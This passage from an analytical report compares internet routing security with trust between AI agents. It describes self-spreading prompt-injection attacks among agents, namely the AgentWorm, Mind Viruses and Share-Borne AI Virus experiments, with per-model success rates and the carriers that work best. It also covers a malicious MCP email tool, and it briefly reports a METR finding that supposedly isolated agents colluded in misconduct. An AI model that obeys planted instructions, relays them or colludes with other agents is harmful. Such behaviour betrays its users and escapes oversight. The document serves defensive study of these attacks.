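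Rewording makes an agent's error harder to trace. Investigators can search public archives for a leaked route's prefix months later, and Xie and colleagues could track their codeword because they counted only exact copies. In the Lisbon example, a search for "free cancellation until 3 April" would miss the claim after one handoff, when it has become "flexible until April", and again at the insurer's agent, where it has become a reason not to buy insurance.

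An error passed between agents is also harder to take back than a bad route. When a network withdraws a route, it notifies the neighbours it sent the route to, and they notify theirs. If the hotel's agent detects its misreading, it can correct the agency's agent, but it has no record that the insurer's agent exists. The correction reaches the traveller's insurance decision only if the agency's agent passes it on and the assistant has kept track of which of its later choices depended on the date.

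## How does deliberate manipulation pass from agent to agent?

An attacker can write text that includes an instruction for each agent to repeat it to the next, whereas an honest error spreads because agents happen to repeat it.

### From one injected instruction to a chain

Prompt injection works because a language model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest of its input. OpenAI has said the problem may never be fully solved in AI browsers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

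Suppose someone leaves a review of the Lisbon hotel that contains an instruction addressed to AI agents, and the hotel's agent reads it while answering a question about noise. If the agent obeys, the injection has succeeded against one agent, but three more things must happen for it to spread. The hotel's agent must still have the instruction when it next writes to another agent, which usually means storing it in a memory file. It must then include the instruction in its message, and the travel agency's agent must accept it. If each of these steps has a 70% chance, the instruction crosses one handoff 34% of the time and two in a row 12% of the time.

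The agency's agent may be easier to persuade than the hotel's, because the instruction now comes from a business partner. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites a test by Lupinacci and colleagues in which all 18 models carried out malicious requests from other agents that they would have refused from people. This trust can also give an attacker access to more powerful agents. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026), a manipulated agent with few permissions sent text to an agent that could run programs, and the second agent carried out the attacker's instructions with its own, wider permissions.

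### Three early demonstrations

Morris II, by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, showed that a planted prompt could copy itself between email assistants. The assistants stored incoming mail and looked up old messages when drafting new ones, so a planted email could end up in outgoing mail. Morris II is named after the Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program that disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time according to Bucknall and colleagues.

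In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari showed the same kind of spread among agents that message one another directly. In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues used an image instead of text. They simulated up to a million agents that talked in pairs, and a doctored image in a single agent's memory could eventually reach them all.

Later work on Agent Smith has focused on stopping the image from spreading. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) explains that agents store images in albums and the attacker designs the image so that agents retrieve it repeatedly. Earlier defences gave every agent a shared "cure", but agents then kept retrieving it, which made their behaviour less varied. The paper's method identifies infected agents and cleans only those.

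The early systems were simplified models of how agents might work. In 2026 researchers turned to software that people use, mainly OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with more than 40,000 active installations.

### Success at each step

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network of OpenClaw agents. In each trial, an infected agent had up to three attempts to persuade a clean one. The attack succeeded only if the clean agent stored the instruction in its own configuration file, carried out a harmful action after a restart, and passed the instruction on in a new conversation.

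| Model | Stored the instruction | Carried out the action | Passed it on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Overall, the attack succeeded 63% of the time. Agents that resisted mostly did so at the first step. In a separate test of 90 infected agents, none had removed the instruction after five restarts. Kimi-K2.5 sometimes refused the harmful action but passed the instruction on anyway, so an agent can spread an attack without carrying it out.

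The instruction spread best inside an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace. This method succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for a direct message and 51% for a web page. In chains of up to five hops, the add-on travelled 4.8 hops on average and the direct message 3.0. Each agent reworded the direct message, and a coordinator's order could become a suggestion from a peer. With an add-on or a web page, each agent only had to point the next one to the same copy.

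### Ideas and documents as carriers

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could spread ideas by persuasion. In a team of six coding agents, one agent promoted an idea, such as whale welfare or the supremacy of AI over humans, to the others. An automated search improved the wording over many rounds. Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash adopted the idea of AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Ideas rarely spread when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to convince the rest.

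The researchers also ran chains of up to ten hops, in which agents met in pairs and kept only their files after each meeting. Some ideas survived all ten hops, but many changed along the way. A call for AI rights became a tradition of treating other minds as real, with no position on rights. A message about American dominance became a remark about the type of computer the agents ran on.

Instructions to perform an action spread more steadily, because they included a directive to copy the text exactly. An agent that stored such an instruction in a file it loads at the start of every session infected the next agent 55% of the time. When the instruction was in a different file, the rate was 17%, mainly because the agent never mentioned it.

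In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the assistants could not message one another, but their users exchanged reports, code and other files in 36 simulated workflows of 3 to 12 people each. An assistant that read a poisoned document might remember its instruction and write it into a later document for someone else. In the main version of the attack, the assistant also sent each new document to the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the full text.

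| Model | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Runs reaching hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% |

The figures for later hops are probably too low, because many workflows ended while the attack was still spreading. After reading a poisoned document, assistants adopted the goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were poisoned, so lack of exposure limited the spread more than resistance did.

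Zha and Wang showed that an attack can cross between different kinds of agent software. The attack spread three hops both within each of three unnamed platforms and across platforms, with no human action after the first message. The agents woke on a schedule, reread their stored notes and posted messages that infected other agents. The paper gives few success rates, and the two models it names, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were old by 2026.

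### Defences tested

Warnings produced conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues gave agents security advice taken from the OpenClaw community. General caution cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%, and a specific rule against changing configuration files at another agent's request cut it to 37%. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, even when the researchers searched for new wording to defeat it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the instruction.

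The difference may come from the models and how the attack arrived. Zhang and colleagues included attacks delivered through add-ons, which agents have reason to regard as ordinary software. They also found agents that gave equal authority to the warning and the planted instruction in the same file, and followed whichever was easier to act on.

Restrictions outside the model were more reliable. When Zhang and colleagues limited which programs an agent could run, the harmful actions stopped, but 75% of agents still stored the instruction and 70% still passed it on. With a sandbox, which discards the agent's changes to its files at the end of each session, no agent stored the instruction, acted on it or passed it on. None of the 50 user backups and live configurations the team found on GitHub used either protection, though 31 required a login. More careful operators may be less likely to publish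 such files, so this sample may understate how many operators use protections.

Zha and Wang's defence labels text from outside and everything an agent writes after reading it. An agent loses the power to take risky actions once it reads outside text, and it cannot reload labelled text while it has that power. The defence blocked every attack chain they tried on one platform. They also prove that no persistent attack can spread if the labels are complete and the program controls every relevant read and action.

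However, their list of risky actions includes sending messages to other agents. If the travel agency's agent applied the rule strictly, it could not contact the hotel after reading a request from the traveller's assistant. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* states more generally that defences that reduce the spread of attacks also reduce legitimate cooperation.

A filter on what agents remember would interfere less. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier that looked for instructions from someone other than the user caught every infected memory from the main attack, but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. The researchers did not design that attack to evade the classifier, so an attacker who tried to evade it might succeed.

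### The projection to 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues used their success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed each infected agent meets five others in every cycle. At the average success rate of 63%, an infected agent would infect about 3.2 of those five (5 × 0.63) at the start of the outbreak. The figure is 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5.

They also assumed that operators clean 5% of infected agents in each cycle, and that a cleaned agent can be infected again. The outbreak then settles at a level where new infections balance recoveries. If *k* is the number of agents met per cycle, *p* the success rate and γ the recovery rate, the share infected in the long run is:

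1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] / ln(1 + *kp*)

The logarithms convert rates per cycle into continuous rates. For Kimi-K2.5, the formula gives 1 − 0.051/1.10, or about 95%.

| Recovery per cycle | Kimi-K2.5 | Minimax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% infected | 97% infected |
| 50% | 37% infected | 58% infected |

Only the success rates come from measurements. The five contacts, the recovery rates, and the equal connectivity and vulnerability of all agents are assumptions.

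The projection depends more on its assumptions than on the measured success rate. If the success rate were 5% instead of 63%, the formula would still leave 77% of agents infected at the lower recovery rate. The outbreak would die out only if the success rate fell to about 1%. The projection shows what would happen if infected agents met many others and people rarely cleaned them, but it is not evidence that those conditions hold.

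*Share-Borne AI Virus* offers a partial comparison because it tracks the spread of an attack in simulated groups of 30 assistants. The attack reached 60% to 100% of them, depending on the model and group, and some chains were eight hops long. Assistants infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. But infections rose at a roughly steady rate of about one every two time steps, without the explosive early growth in the projection. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most active fifth caused 69% of the transmissions, an unevenness that a model with equal connections leaves out.

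### Outside the laboratory

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has been the largest public test of agents interacting with strangers. Riegler and Gautam found 506 posts with prompt injections there within 72 hours. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading messages, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

*When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that some attacks came from people who bypassed the site's check for agents and ran injection campaigns themselves. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days and classed 31.9% of attacks as social engineering, which relies on persuasion, and only 3.7% as prompt injection. Attack posts drew six times as much engagement as ordinary ones. But 88.8% of comments were shallow and agents seldom reciprocated, so an attack that needs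 a long conversation would have had few opportunities.

Filtering out instructions would not be a simple remedy, because agents appear to give one another instructions routinely. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found language that could prompt an action in 18.4% of 39,026 posts, though the word list it used cannot separate malicious instructions from useful ones.

The best-documented case of real harm involved a tool and did not spread by itself. Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025 a developer published an unofficial MCP server under Postmark's name on npm, a public library of software packages. According to Postmark's *Security Alert*, the developer "built trust over 15 versions" before adding hidden code in version 1.0.16. Koi, the security firm that discovered the code, found that a single line copied every email to an outside address.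 An agent using the tool would see only that its email had gone out.

The developer may have earned users' trust in only two days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and, guessing that a fifth were in active use, estimated that about 300 organisations were affected. The developer deleted the package after Koi got in touch, but versions that people had already installed kept working and copying emails.

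### Four kinds of failure

The Postmark server involved both a false identity and a supplier who turned malicious. A digital signature reveals only the false identity.

| Failure | Example | Would a signature reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A false identity | A developer publishes a tool under Postmark's name. | Yes, if the user checks it against a key known to be Postmark's. |
| A genuine agent that an attacker has compromised | An OpenClaw agent stores an attacker's instruction and follows it. | No. The agent still signs messages with its own key. |
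| A genuine agent or tool that turns bad | A developer adds code that copies emails to an established tool. | No. The developer can sign the bad version too. |
| An honest agent that relays bad content | An assistant copies a poisoned passage into a report. | No. The signature correctly shows that the assistant wrote the report. |

A false identity resembles a forged route, but the other failures involve participants using their true identities. Bucknall and colleagues likewise conclude that authentication and verification are essential for MCP but unlikely to be enough.

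Signing configuration files and relayed passages could also help with some of these failures. If an operator signed an agent's configuration file, they could detect any later change to it. But OpenClaw agents edit some of these files in normal use, so the operator would have to decide which ones should never change. An original author's signature on a passage could show that the assistant was only relaying it, provided the assistant copied it word for word.

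An agent can also start misbehaving without an outside attacker. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that hundreds of agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated and taken part in collective misconduct, even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

### Do small test networks predict open ones?

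Manipulation would probably spread less in open networks than it did in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real channels carry other messages, that people may notice a suspicious request, and that operators use different settings. When Papadopoulos and colleagues moved their chain to a simulated social network, the same search methods failed to produce a message that spread. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the instruction. Only a version that also used conventional malicious code had moderate success, on one model.

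Agents also sometimes refuse. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a person tried several disguised instructions to get an agent to broadcast malicious text to others, and the agent rejected them all. This was one agent in one case study, so it doesn't show how common refusal is.

Failed attacks in such tests are still a concern because they may reflect limited effort by the researchers. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the search for an attack on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 test jobs. Early on, it had been about as unsuccessful as the search against Grok 4.6, which the researchers abandoned after 571 jobs because of the cost. A criminal with more money might have continued. The paper also cites OpenAI's report that self-copying injections emerged during its own security training, although they had no effect outside simulated tools.

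Open networks also expose agents to more possible sources of infection. In one of the 30-assistant simulations, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led directly or indirectly to 22 of the 30 infections. Cleaning an assistant's memory would not have helped for long if it then read that document again. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, calculate from published injection rates that one compromised agent could start an outbreak in a channel with ten readers, even if they all used the most resistant model in one benchmark. With ten readers, a success rate just above 10% is enough for each infected agent to infect more than one other on average. This too is an extrapolation, and it assumes that each new victim can post to a similar channel.

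Large numbers of agents can cause harm even when they pass no instructions to each other. Wang and Saxena showed a fake news headline to three models, and each sold its whole holding of a stock. They then simulated a market with 400 agents that made the same decisions, and the headline caused a crash in every run. Each sale lowered the price for the other agents, so manipulation of a shared source spread through the market without any agent persuading another.

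The experiments are good evidence that self-spreading attacks work on real agent software, but weak evidence of how fast or far they would spread in an open network. To predict that, researchers would need to know how often agents from different owners read one another's text, how many keep it, and how quickly someone removes it. Moltbook provides some evidence on the first, but it is a social network where most comments are shallow, so it may be a poor guide to businesses whose agents exchange work every day.

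## Which routing defences would work for agents, and which would not?

Most of the attacks in the worm experiments came through genuine agents, so checking identity alone would not have stopped them. Routing also has defences that limit what a neighbour may relay, how much it may send and how specific its claims may be. Several of these have workable equivalents for agents. They suit claims about authority, because somebody can sign for those, but they offer little protection against false claims about the world.

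### What agent protocols verify today

An agent that receives a message might want to know who sent it, whether the sender's description of itself is genuine, whether a user authorised the request, and who passed it on. The table shows how A2A, MCP and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) deal with these questions. ANP is for agents that find one another on an open network. It gives each agent a decentralised identifier, a name tied to a public key. The agent proves that the name is its own by signing with the matching private key.

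| Question | A2A | MCP | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is at the other end? | A web certificate ties the connection to a domain name | A web certificate, for remote servers | A key ties the agent to its identifier |
| Is the description genuine? | The provider may sign the agent card | Tool descriptions need no signature | Agents declare their own abilities, and checks are partial |
| Did the user authorise this? | The server checks credentials and decides what they allow | Optional; if used, the server checks a token issued for it | Less developed than identity |
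| Who passed the request on? | No standard record | No standard record, and a server may not forward the user's token | Little on accountability along the chain |

Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, say that only ANP guarantees identity cryptographically. But a key does not show who controls it, and they note that a malicious agent on an open ANP network can still claim valuable skills to attract work. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, find that ANP's published design covers access control less fully than identity, and that A2A has no standard for delegation chains.

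An A2A card has a signature field, which specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists as optional. To sign a card, software puts its contents into a standard order, computes a short digest of them and signs the digest. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, says both development kits it covers include the tools for this. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from the software company API7, adds that somebody still has to decide which signers to accept, where to get their keys and what to do when a key is revoked.

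The example code in *card signing*, the manual for the AG2 agent framework, always checks the signature with a public key the client already has, so an impostor can't point the client to its own key. But somebody has to obtain the right key for each partner beforehand, and if the client also accepts unsigned cards, an impostor can leave the signature out. Networks face the same difficulty with routes that have no ROA.

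MCP has detailed rules for tokens, the digital passes that let a client use a server on someone's behalf. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional for developers. If they include it, the client must name the server it wants to use when it requests a token, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other. A malicious calendar server therefore cannot reuse the traveller's token at her bank. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, this protection works only if the service issuing the tokens can tie each one to a named server.

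### Twelve risks in four protocols

Anbiaee and colleagues, from the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, compared MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora, a protocol in which agents negotiate their own message formats. They listed twelve weaknesses, such as missing identity checks, overly broad permissions and unsigned updates, with four each for the setup, operation and updating stages of an agent's lifecycle. For each protocol, they rated every weakness from 1 to 3 on how easily an attacker could exploit it and on how much harm would follow, then multiplied the two scores. A product of 6 or 9 meant high risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 1 or 2 low.

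MCP and Agora did worst, largely because new tools and agents can join with little proof of who they are. A2A was in between. ANP did best at setup, but even at that stage, no protocol had a low risk for every weakness. Updating was a medium to high risk in all four protocols, because nothing makes the different owners withdraw old permissions or outdated versions together.

These ratings are judgements based on the protocols' designs, and some are out of date. Anbiaee and colleagues describe A2A cards as unsigned, but version 1.0, which ai-era.pages.dev's *A2A Protocol* dates to 12 March 2026, allows signatures. Anbiaee and colleagues also rate several A2A weaknesses as less serious because its tokens confine an intruder to one agent. That is reasonable for stolen access but too optimistic for manipulated text, which can reach the next agent without a stolen token.

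The researchers then tested one weakness by connecting an MCP client to two servers, one genuine and one malicious, that offered a payment tool under the same name. The client authorised a payment 100 times under each of seven conditions.

| How the client chose a tool | Attacker's advantage | Payments sent to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| First in the list | Its server came first | 100 of 100 |
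| Best match to the request | Reassuring words in its description | 100 of 100 |
| Best match, with ties broken at random | An exact copy of the genuine description | 52 of 100 |

When the genuine server had the advantage instead, no payments went astray. The client was a simple selection program, so the results follow almost directly from its rules and do not show how often a real assistant would choose the wrong server. They do show that MCP has no equivalent of a ROA to establish who owns a tool name, even though two servers can offer the same name, just as two networks can announce the same prefix.

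### ROAs and signed authority

With a ROA, an address holder authorises one network to announce its block. For agents, a person or company would authorise one agent to act for them. The traveller or her bank could sign a permission for her assistant to book one hotel in Lisbon this week for up to 450 euros, and the hotel's agent could check it before accepting the booking.

The Swiss company MolTrust has built a system of this kind. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026), the company's own account, includes a sample permission that a bank issues to a shopping agent. The agent may place orders with one shop but may not use the shop's administration pages. The permission caps the value of each transaction, allows up to 20 transactions an hour between 08:00 and 20:00, and expires after three months. The agent may not delegate the permission to another agent.

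A permission that names an agent's public key is in one respect stronger than a ROA, which a route with a forged origin can satisfy, because an impostor cannot use the permission without the private key.

Agents have no agreed source of authority comparable to the five registries that hand out internet addresses, whose records settle who holds each block. Zou and colleagues propose a Global Agent Registry that would sign an identity card for each agent. Revoking a card would also disable every agent to which its holder had delegated work, so the registry would have at least as much power as an address registry to cut participants off. For payments, banks could serve as the authority without a new global body, because they already know whose money is in each account.

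A signed permission does not control how an agent uses it. If an attacker has manipulated the assistant, the assistant can use a valid permission to book the attacker's own guesthouse for 449 euros.

### Maximum length and narrow permissions

Hetzner's loose ROA authorised small blocks that Hetzner was not announcing, and the Softaculous attackers used one of them. An agent's permissions create the same opening when they cover more than the task requires. An attacker with a token for "managing bookings" could cancel every trip the traveller has planned. Anbiaee and colleagues find that A2A tokens are typically this broad and that the protocol does not require strict expiry times for sensitive operations.

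Under MCP, clients should request only the permissions they need. If a client has too few, the server can refuse its request and list the missing permissions, and the client can then ask for a new token. However, the client should include its earlier permissions when it asks, so that it does not lose them. An assistant that works this way for months may end up with far more authority than any one task requires.

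In Zou and colleagues' design, authority can only shrink as agents pass it on. Suppose the assistant may search, book and pay, while the agency lets its own agent search, book and cancel. A request that passes through both may only search and book, the permissions they share. Each agent signs the smaller set it hands on, so a later configuration mistake cannot enlarge it. MolTrust's permissions follow the same rule.

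Narrow permissions reduce flexibility, as strict ROAs do. If the only room left costs 460 euros, the assistant has to go back to the traveller. Narrow permissions still seem the most useful of the routing defences for agents, because they limit the damage from a hijacked agent, a planted instruction or an honest mistake, and nobody has to work out which occurred.

### ASPA and approved intermediaries

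ASPA exposes forged paths by comparing them with networks' signed lists of providers. A hotel chain could likewise publish a signed list of agencies that may sell its rooms. An assistant offered one of those rooms could then check that the agency was on the list. This would work even if only one chain published a list, but the agency would have to reveal which hotel it was using, and A2A does not require that.

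Zou and colleagues instead propose a signed delegation chain, in which each agent issues a credential to the next. This design resembles BGPsec more than ASPA and has similar weaknesses. The chain breaks if an agent does not take part, and even when every signature is valid, a request can still reach a company the traveller would have refused to deal with.

ASPA also relies on the export rule to give paths a regular shape. Agents' relationships lack this regularity because they change with the task. A hotel chain may sell rooms to an agency in the morning and buy airport transfers from it in the afternoon. A fixed list can specify who may sell the chain's rooms, but not which of the many possible requests between two companies are proper.

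### "Only to customers" and limits on onward sharing

RFC 9234 defines a mark that prevents networks from passing a route to anyone except their customers. The traveller's assistant could similarly mark her passport number "hotel only". The routing mark stays attached to the route and router software enforces it, but an agent may copy the passport number into a new sentence without its mark. A program outside the model could search outgoing messages for the number, but it would miss a paraphrase such as "the guest is a German citizen born in 1961".

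Zha and Wang's labels for untrusted text work because one program controls everything an agent reads and does. Once a message reaches another company, whether its label still works depends on that company's software.

The Agent Exchange Protocol (AEP) applies controls before information leaves its owner. *AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that decide whether to share each item in full, share it without sensitive details or withhold it. An agent can also run a tool on another agent's behalf and return only the result, without sharing the tool itself. Similarly, the assistant could confirm that the traveller's passport is valid for her stay without sending the number. This is a better model for agents than onward limits because it does not rely on every later recipient behaving well.

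### Prefix limits and caps on activity

Providers limit how many prefixes a customer may announce, and operators could similarly limit how many messages an agent sends, how much it spends or how many other agents it contacts. MolTrust's sample permission includes limits on frequency and value. Anbiaee and colleagues warn that A2A has no limit on message queues, which leaves agents open to flooding.

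A limit on contacts would slow a self-spreading attack, but would stop it only if operators also cleaned infected agents quickly. The table shows the results of putting different numbers into the formula that Zhang and colleagues used to project the spread of AgentWorm, while keeping their average success rate of 63%.

| Infected agents cleaned per cycle | Each agent meets five others | Each agent meets one other |
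|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% infected in the long run | 90% infected |
| 50% | 51% infected | The outbreak dies out |

Like prefix limits, these caps miss small attacks. A single fraudulent booking would not exceed a cap of 20 an hour. If new identities are free, an attacker can divide its activity among a thousand agents to keep each one under the cap. A tight cap would also hinder an honest agency that wants to compare 40 hotels.

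### Several locations and independent confirmation

Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a domain from several points on the network, because a local hijack will not affect all of them. An agent could similarly ask several other agents about a hotel's cancellation terms. But matching answers are little evidence if the agent does not know where each one originated, because they may all come from the same source, as with the three matching statements about the April deadline.

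Kroehl describes how MolTrust's software estimates whether participants in a network are independent. It compares the parties that have endorsed each participant. If one participant has ten endorsers and another has nine of the same ten and no others, their overlap is 0.9. This is above the 0.8 threshold, so the software treats the two as one cluster. A fraudster who invents a hundred participants that all endorse one another should therefore gain little.

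Kroehl concedes that endorsements are only a proxy for real independence. They are a poor proxy for whether agents' statements are independent, because two agents with no endorsers in common may still have read the same outdated web page.

Checking the hotel's written terms would help more than gathering ten more opinions. To check identity, the agency could contact the hotel at an address it obtained separately, as APNIC advises providers to do when taking on a new customer.

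### Route monitoring and public logs

Zhang could reconstruct the hijacks of Chinese carriers from public archives, but businesses will not publish their agents' conversations. They could publish their agents' identities and permissions, much as certificate authorities log new certificates. MolTrust already records agent registrations, new credentials and confirmed violations on a public blockchain. A hotel chain that watched such a log could notice a stranger registering an agent in its name.

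Under AEP, each agent records its dealings with other agents as signed entries in a log that it can add to but not alter, and agents exchange parts of their logs. If an agent signs two different entries for the same position, the pair proves misconduct, and other agents can refuse to deal with it. But the log does not expose an agent that makes the same false statement to everyone.

Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* that monitoring should cover the whole delegation chain, so that someone can trace who delegated what and isolate a suspicious agent. For the Lisbon booking, the phone's maker, the travel agency and the hotel chain would all have to keep compatible records and share them when something went wrong, but A2A lets each of them keep its part hidden.

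### The Lisbon booking, with two different failures

The table shows how the checks apply to two cases. In the first, an impostor publishes an agent card in the hotel chain's name on a lookalike domain, and the travel agency's agent finds it in a catalogue. In the second, every agent is genuine, but the hotel's agent misreads a date, and the agency's agent passes on the resulting claim that the traveller can cancel until April.

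| Check | An impostor poses as the hotel | Genuine agents pass on a false date |
|---|---|---|
| Web certificate | Passes, because the certificate matches the lookalike domain | Passes |
| Signed agent card | Fails if the agency already has the hotel chain's key | Passes |
| Signed authority | Fails if the agency demands proof from the chain | Passes |
| Narrow permissions | Passes, but the traveller can lose no more than 450 euros | Passes, with the same limit on the cost of the booking |
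| List of approved agencies | Passes, because the agency is genuine | Passes |
| Limit on onward sharing | Passes, because the impostor appears to be the hotel | Passes |
| Cap on activity | Passes | Passes |
| Independent confirmation | Fails if the agency contacts the hotel at a known address | Fails if an agent reads the written terms |
| Public log | The chain may notice the impostor, perhaps too late | An investigator can see later who made the claim |

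Three checks could expose the impostor before the agency books, but each requires the agency to demand proof or to have reliable information in advance. Only independent confirmation could expose the false date in time. If an attacker hijacked the hotel's own agent, the results would match the right-hand column, because that agent would still have the chain's key and all its permissions.

### What have the new trust protocols shown?

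InterSAGE, MolTrust and AEP each combine several of these defences, but the evidence for them differs widely.

| Proposal | What exists | Published tests |
|---|---|---|
| InterSAGE | A design | None |
| MolTrust | A live service with dozens of agents | A demonstration of its trust calculation, with no testing under attack |
| AEP | A working version in a simulated network | Up to 64 ordinary agents and two attackers, plus a test with more attackers |

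Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave proofs, performance measurements and deployment to later publications. They compare InterSAGE with more than 50 related efforts and conclude that no other architecture enforces identity, discovery, trust negotiation and accountability together, though InterSAGE does not yet enforce them either. Its rule that permissions can only shrink is sound, but other systems, including MolTrust's, already have it.

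MolTrust's service for issuing and checking permissions has run since March 2026. When it returns the verdict "deny", the action stops only if the company that operates the agent chooses to obey. Kroehl's main proposal is more ambitious. It is meant to let outsiders check whether a marketplace follows its own published rules for admitting agents. Anyone could repeat the calculation from published data, as any network can validate ROAs for itself. The target version gives a positive result only if five conditions hold:

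- 31 days have passed since the thresholds were fixed, without a valid objection;
- at least 101 vetted organisations take part;
- they form at least four separate clusters;
- no organisation has more than 10% of the voting weight;
- no cluster has more than 33%.

These conditions measure how broad and evenly spread participation is. On their own, they seem unlikely to reveal that a marketplace had wrongly turned an agent away, and they do not test whether an agent's statements are true. The calculation runs as a demonstration with lower thresholds, but the register of organisations it needs does not yet exist.

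AEP has the most evidence behind it. Agents in its tests worked on coding, research and everyday services, while one attacker tried to steal private information and another tried to plant false knowledge. Every planted item entered the agents' work under A2A, ANP, Agora and ACP (another agent protocol), compared with at most 5.41% under AEP.

That comparison favours AEP, because those protocols carry messages and leave filtering to whoever builds the agent. When Wang and colleagues tested AEP without its safety gate, which screens what agents release and accept, planted items succeeded every time and 35.6% of private items leaked. The log and the other parts of the protocol evidently did not stop these attacks by themselves. With the gate in place, the highest success rate still rose with the size of the network, from zero with four ordinary agents to 2.9% with 16 and 5.41% with 64, though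 three sizes are too few to project the trend to an open network.

Another of their tests, in which 40% of the agents returned plausible but corrupted material, is stronger evidence for the protocol as a whole. Task scores fell by 50% with A2A plus an outside filter, and by 3.5% with AEP. AEP agents learned to avoid the malicious agents, whose share of contacts fell from 50% early in the test to zero later. However, these attackers misbehaved once other agents contacted them. A system that relies on past conduct would have favoured the false Postmark tool, because its early versions were harmless.

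The tests were also small, with six ordinary tasks in a typical run. With 10% of agents malicious, adding the filter to A2A increased the loss from 1.7% to 35.7%. The filter may have blocked useful material, or the figures may be very noisy.

### Where the comparison with routing fails

No registry records which of agents' statements are true, but some statements are about things that one party has the authority to decide. The hotel chain sets its own cancellation terms, so its reservation system could sign "free cancellation until 4 March" in a fixed format, and the agency's agent could pass that on unchanged. The assistant would then have the right date even if both agents described it wrongly. Nobody has the same authority over the claim that a traveller does not need insurance. Routing's methods would therefore apply to more of what agents exchange if designers put prices, dates and terms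 in signed fields instead of prose.

Permission is also harder to define for agents. A router can check whether a prefix lies inside an authorised block by comparing numbers, but whether "arrange my trip" includes buying insurance depends on what the traveller meant. The new protocols largely avoid this question by enforcing only what software can compare. MolTrust matches the web address of a request against allowed patterns, so it can let an agent place orders but cannot check whether an order is sensible. InterSAGE enforces a fixed list of technical permissions, such as reading files, while labels such as "legal review" only help agents find one another. An assistant with permission to send messages can therefore still send the wrong one.

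Independent checks are also hard to get when many agents run on the same model. Suppose, as an invented example, that three agents check a claim and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three are wrong together in 0.1% of cases. If half of each agent's errors come from a flaw in a model they share, all three are wrong together in about 5% of cases, or 50 times as often. A shared flaw raises the rate of joint errors in this way whenever it misleads all the agents on the same question. Using agents from different companies does not help if the companies rent the same model.

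Finally, a model may change within months, while a correct ROA stays correct until the address holder changes its arrangements. An agent's record of good conduct may describe a model that its operator has since replaced. InterSAGE's identity card includes a digest of the agent's code, so new code would need a new card. But many agents use a model hosted by another company. If that company updates the model, the agent's behaviour changes while its code and digest stay the same.

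### Can agents ask, refuse and verify?

Agents can question each other, whereas a router cannot ask the retailer why it is suddenly offering a path to the university. The agency's agent could ask the hotel's agent whether "04/03" means 4 March or 3 April, request the written terms, and refuse to book until it had them. If agents did this reliably, they would need fewer of routing's defences.

AEP builds some of this into the protocol. An agent that receives an unclear request can ask for the missing details or decline to release information. When Wang and colleagues removed the part that plans requests and handles such negotiation, agents still completed every task, but their average score fell from 97 to 33. This is good evidence that clarification improves answers, but it does not show that agents question a statement when they should. The earlier studies of honest errors suggest that they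 often don't, even when they have the evidence to check it.

Asking also brings in more text from the party under suspicion. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that an attacker can persuade an agent to drop its safety limits by disguising the instruction as criticism, for example by telling the agent that its plan is too cautious. Deng and colleagues recommend that message formats separate instructions from content and that software outside the model enforce this. The answer to a question about dates could then contain only a date.

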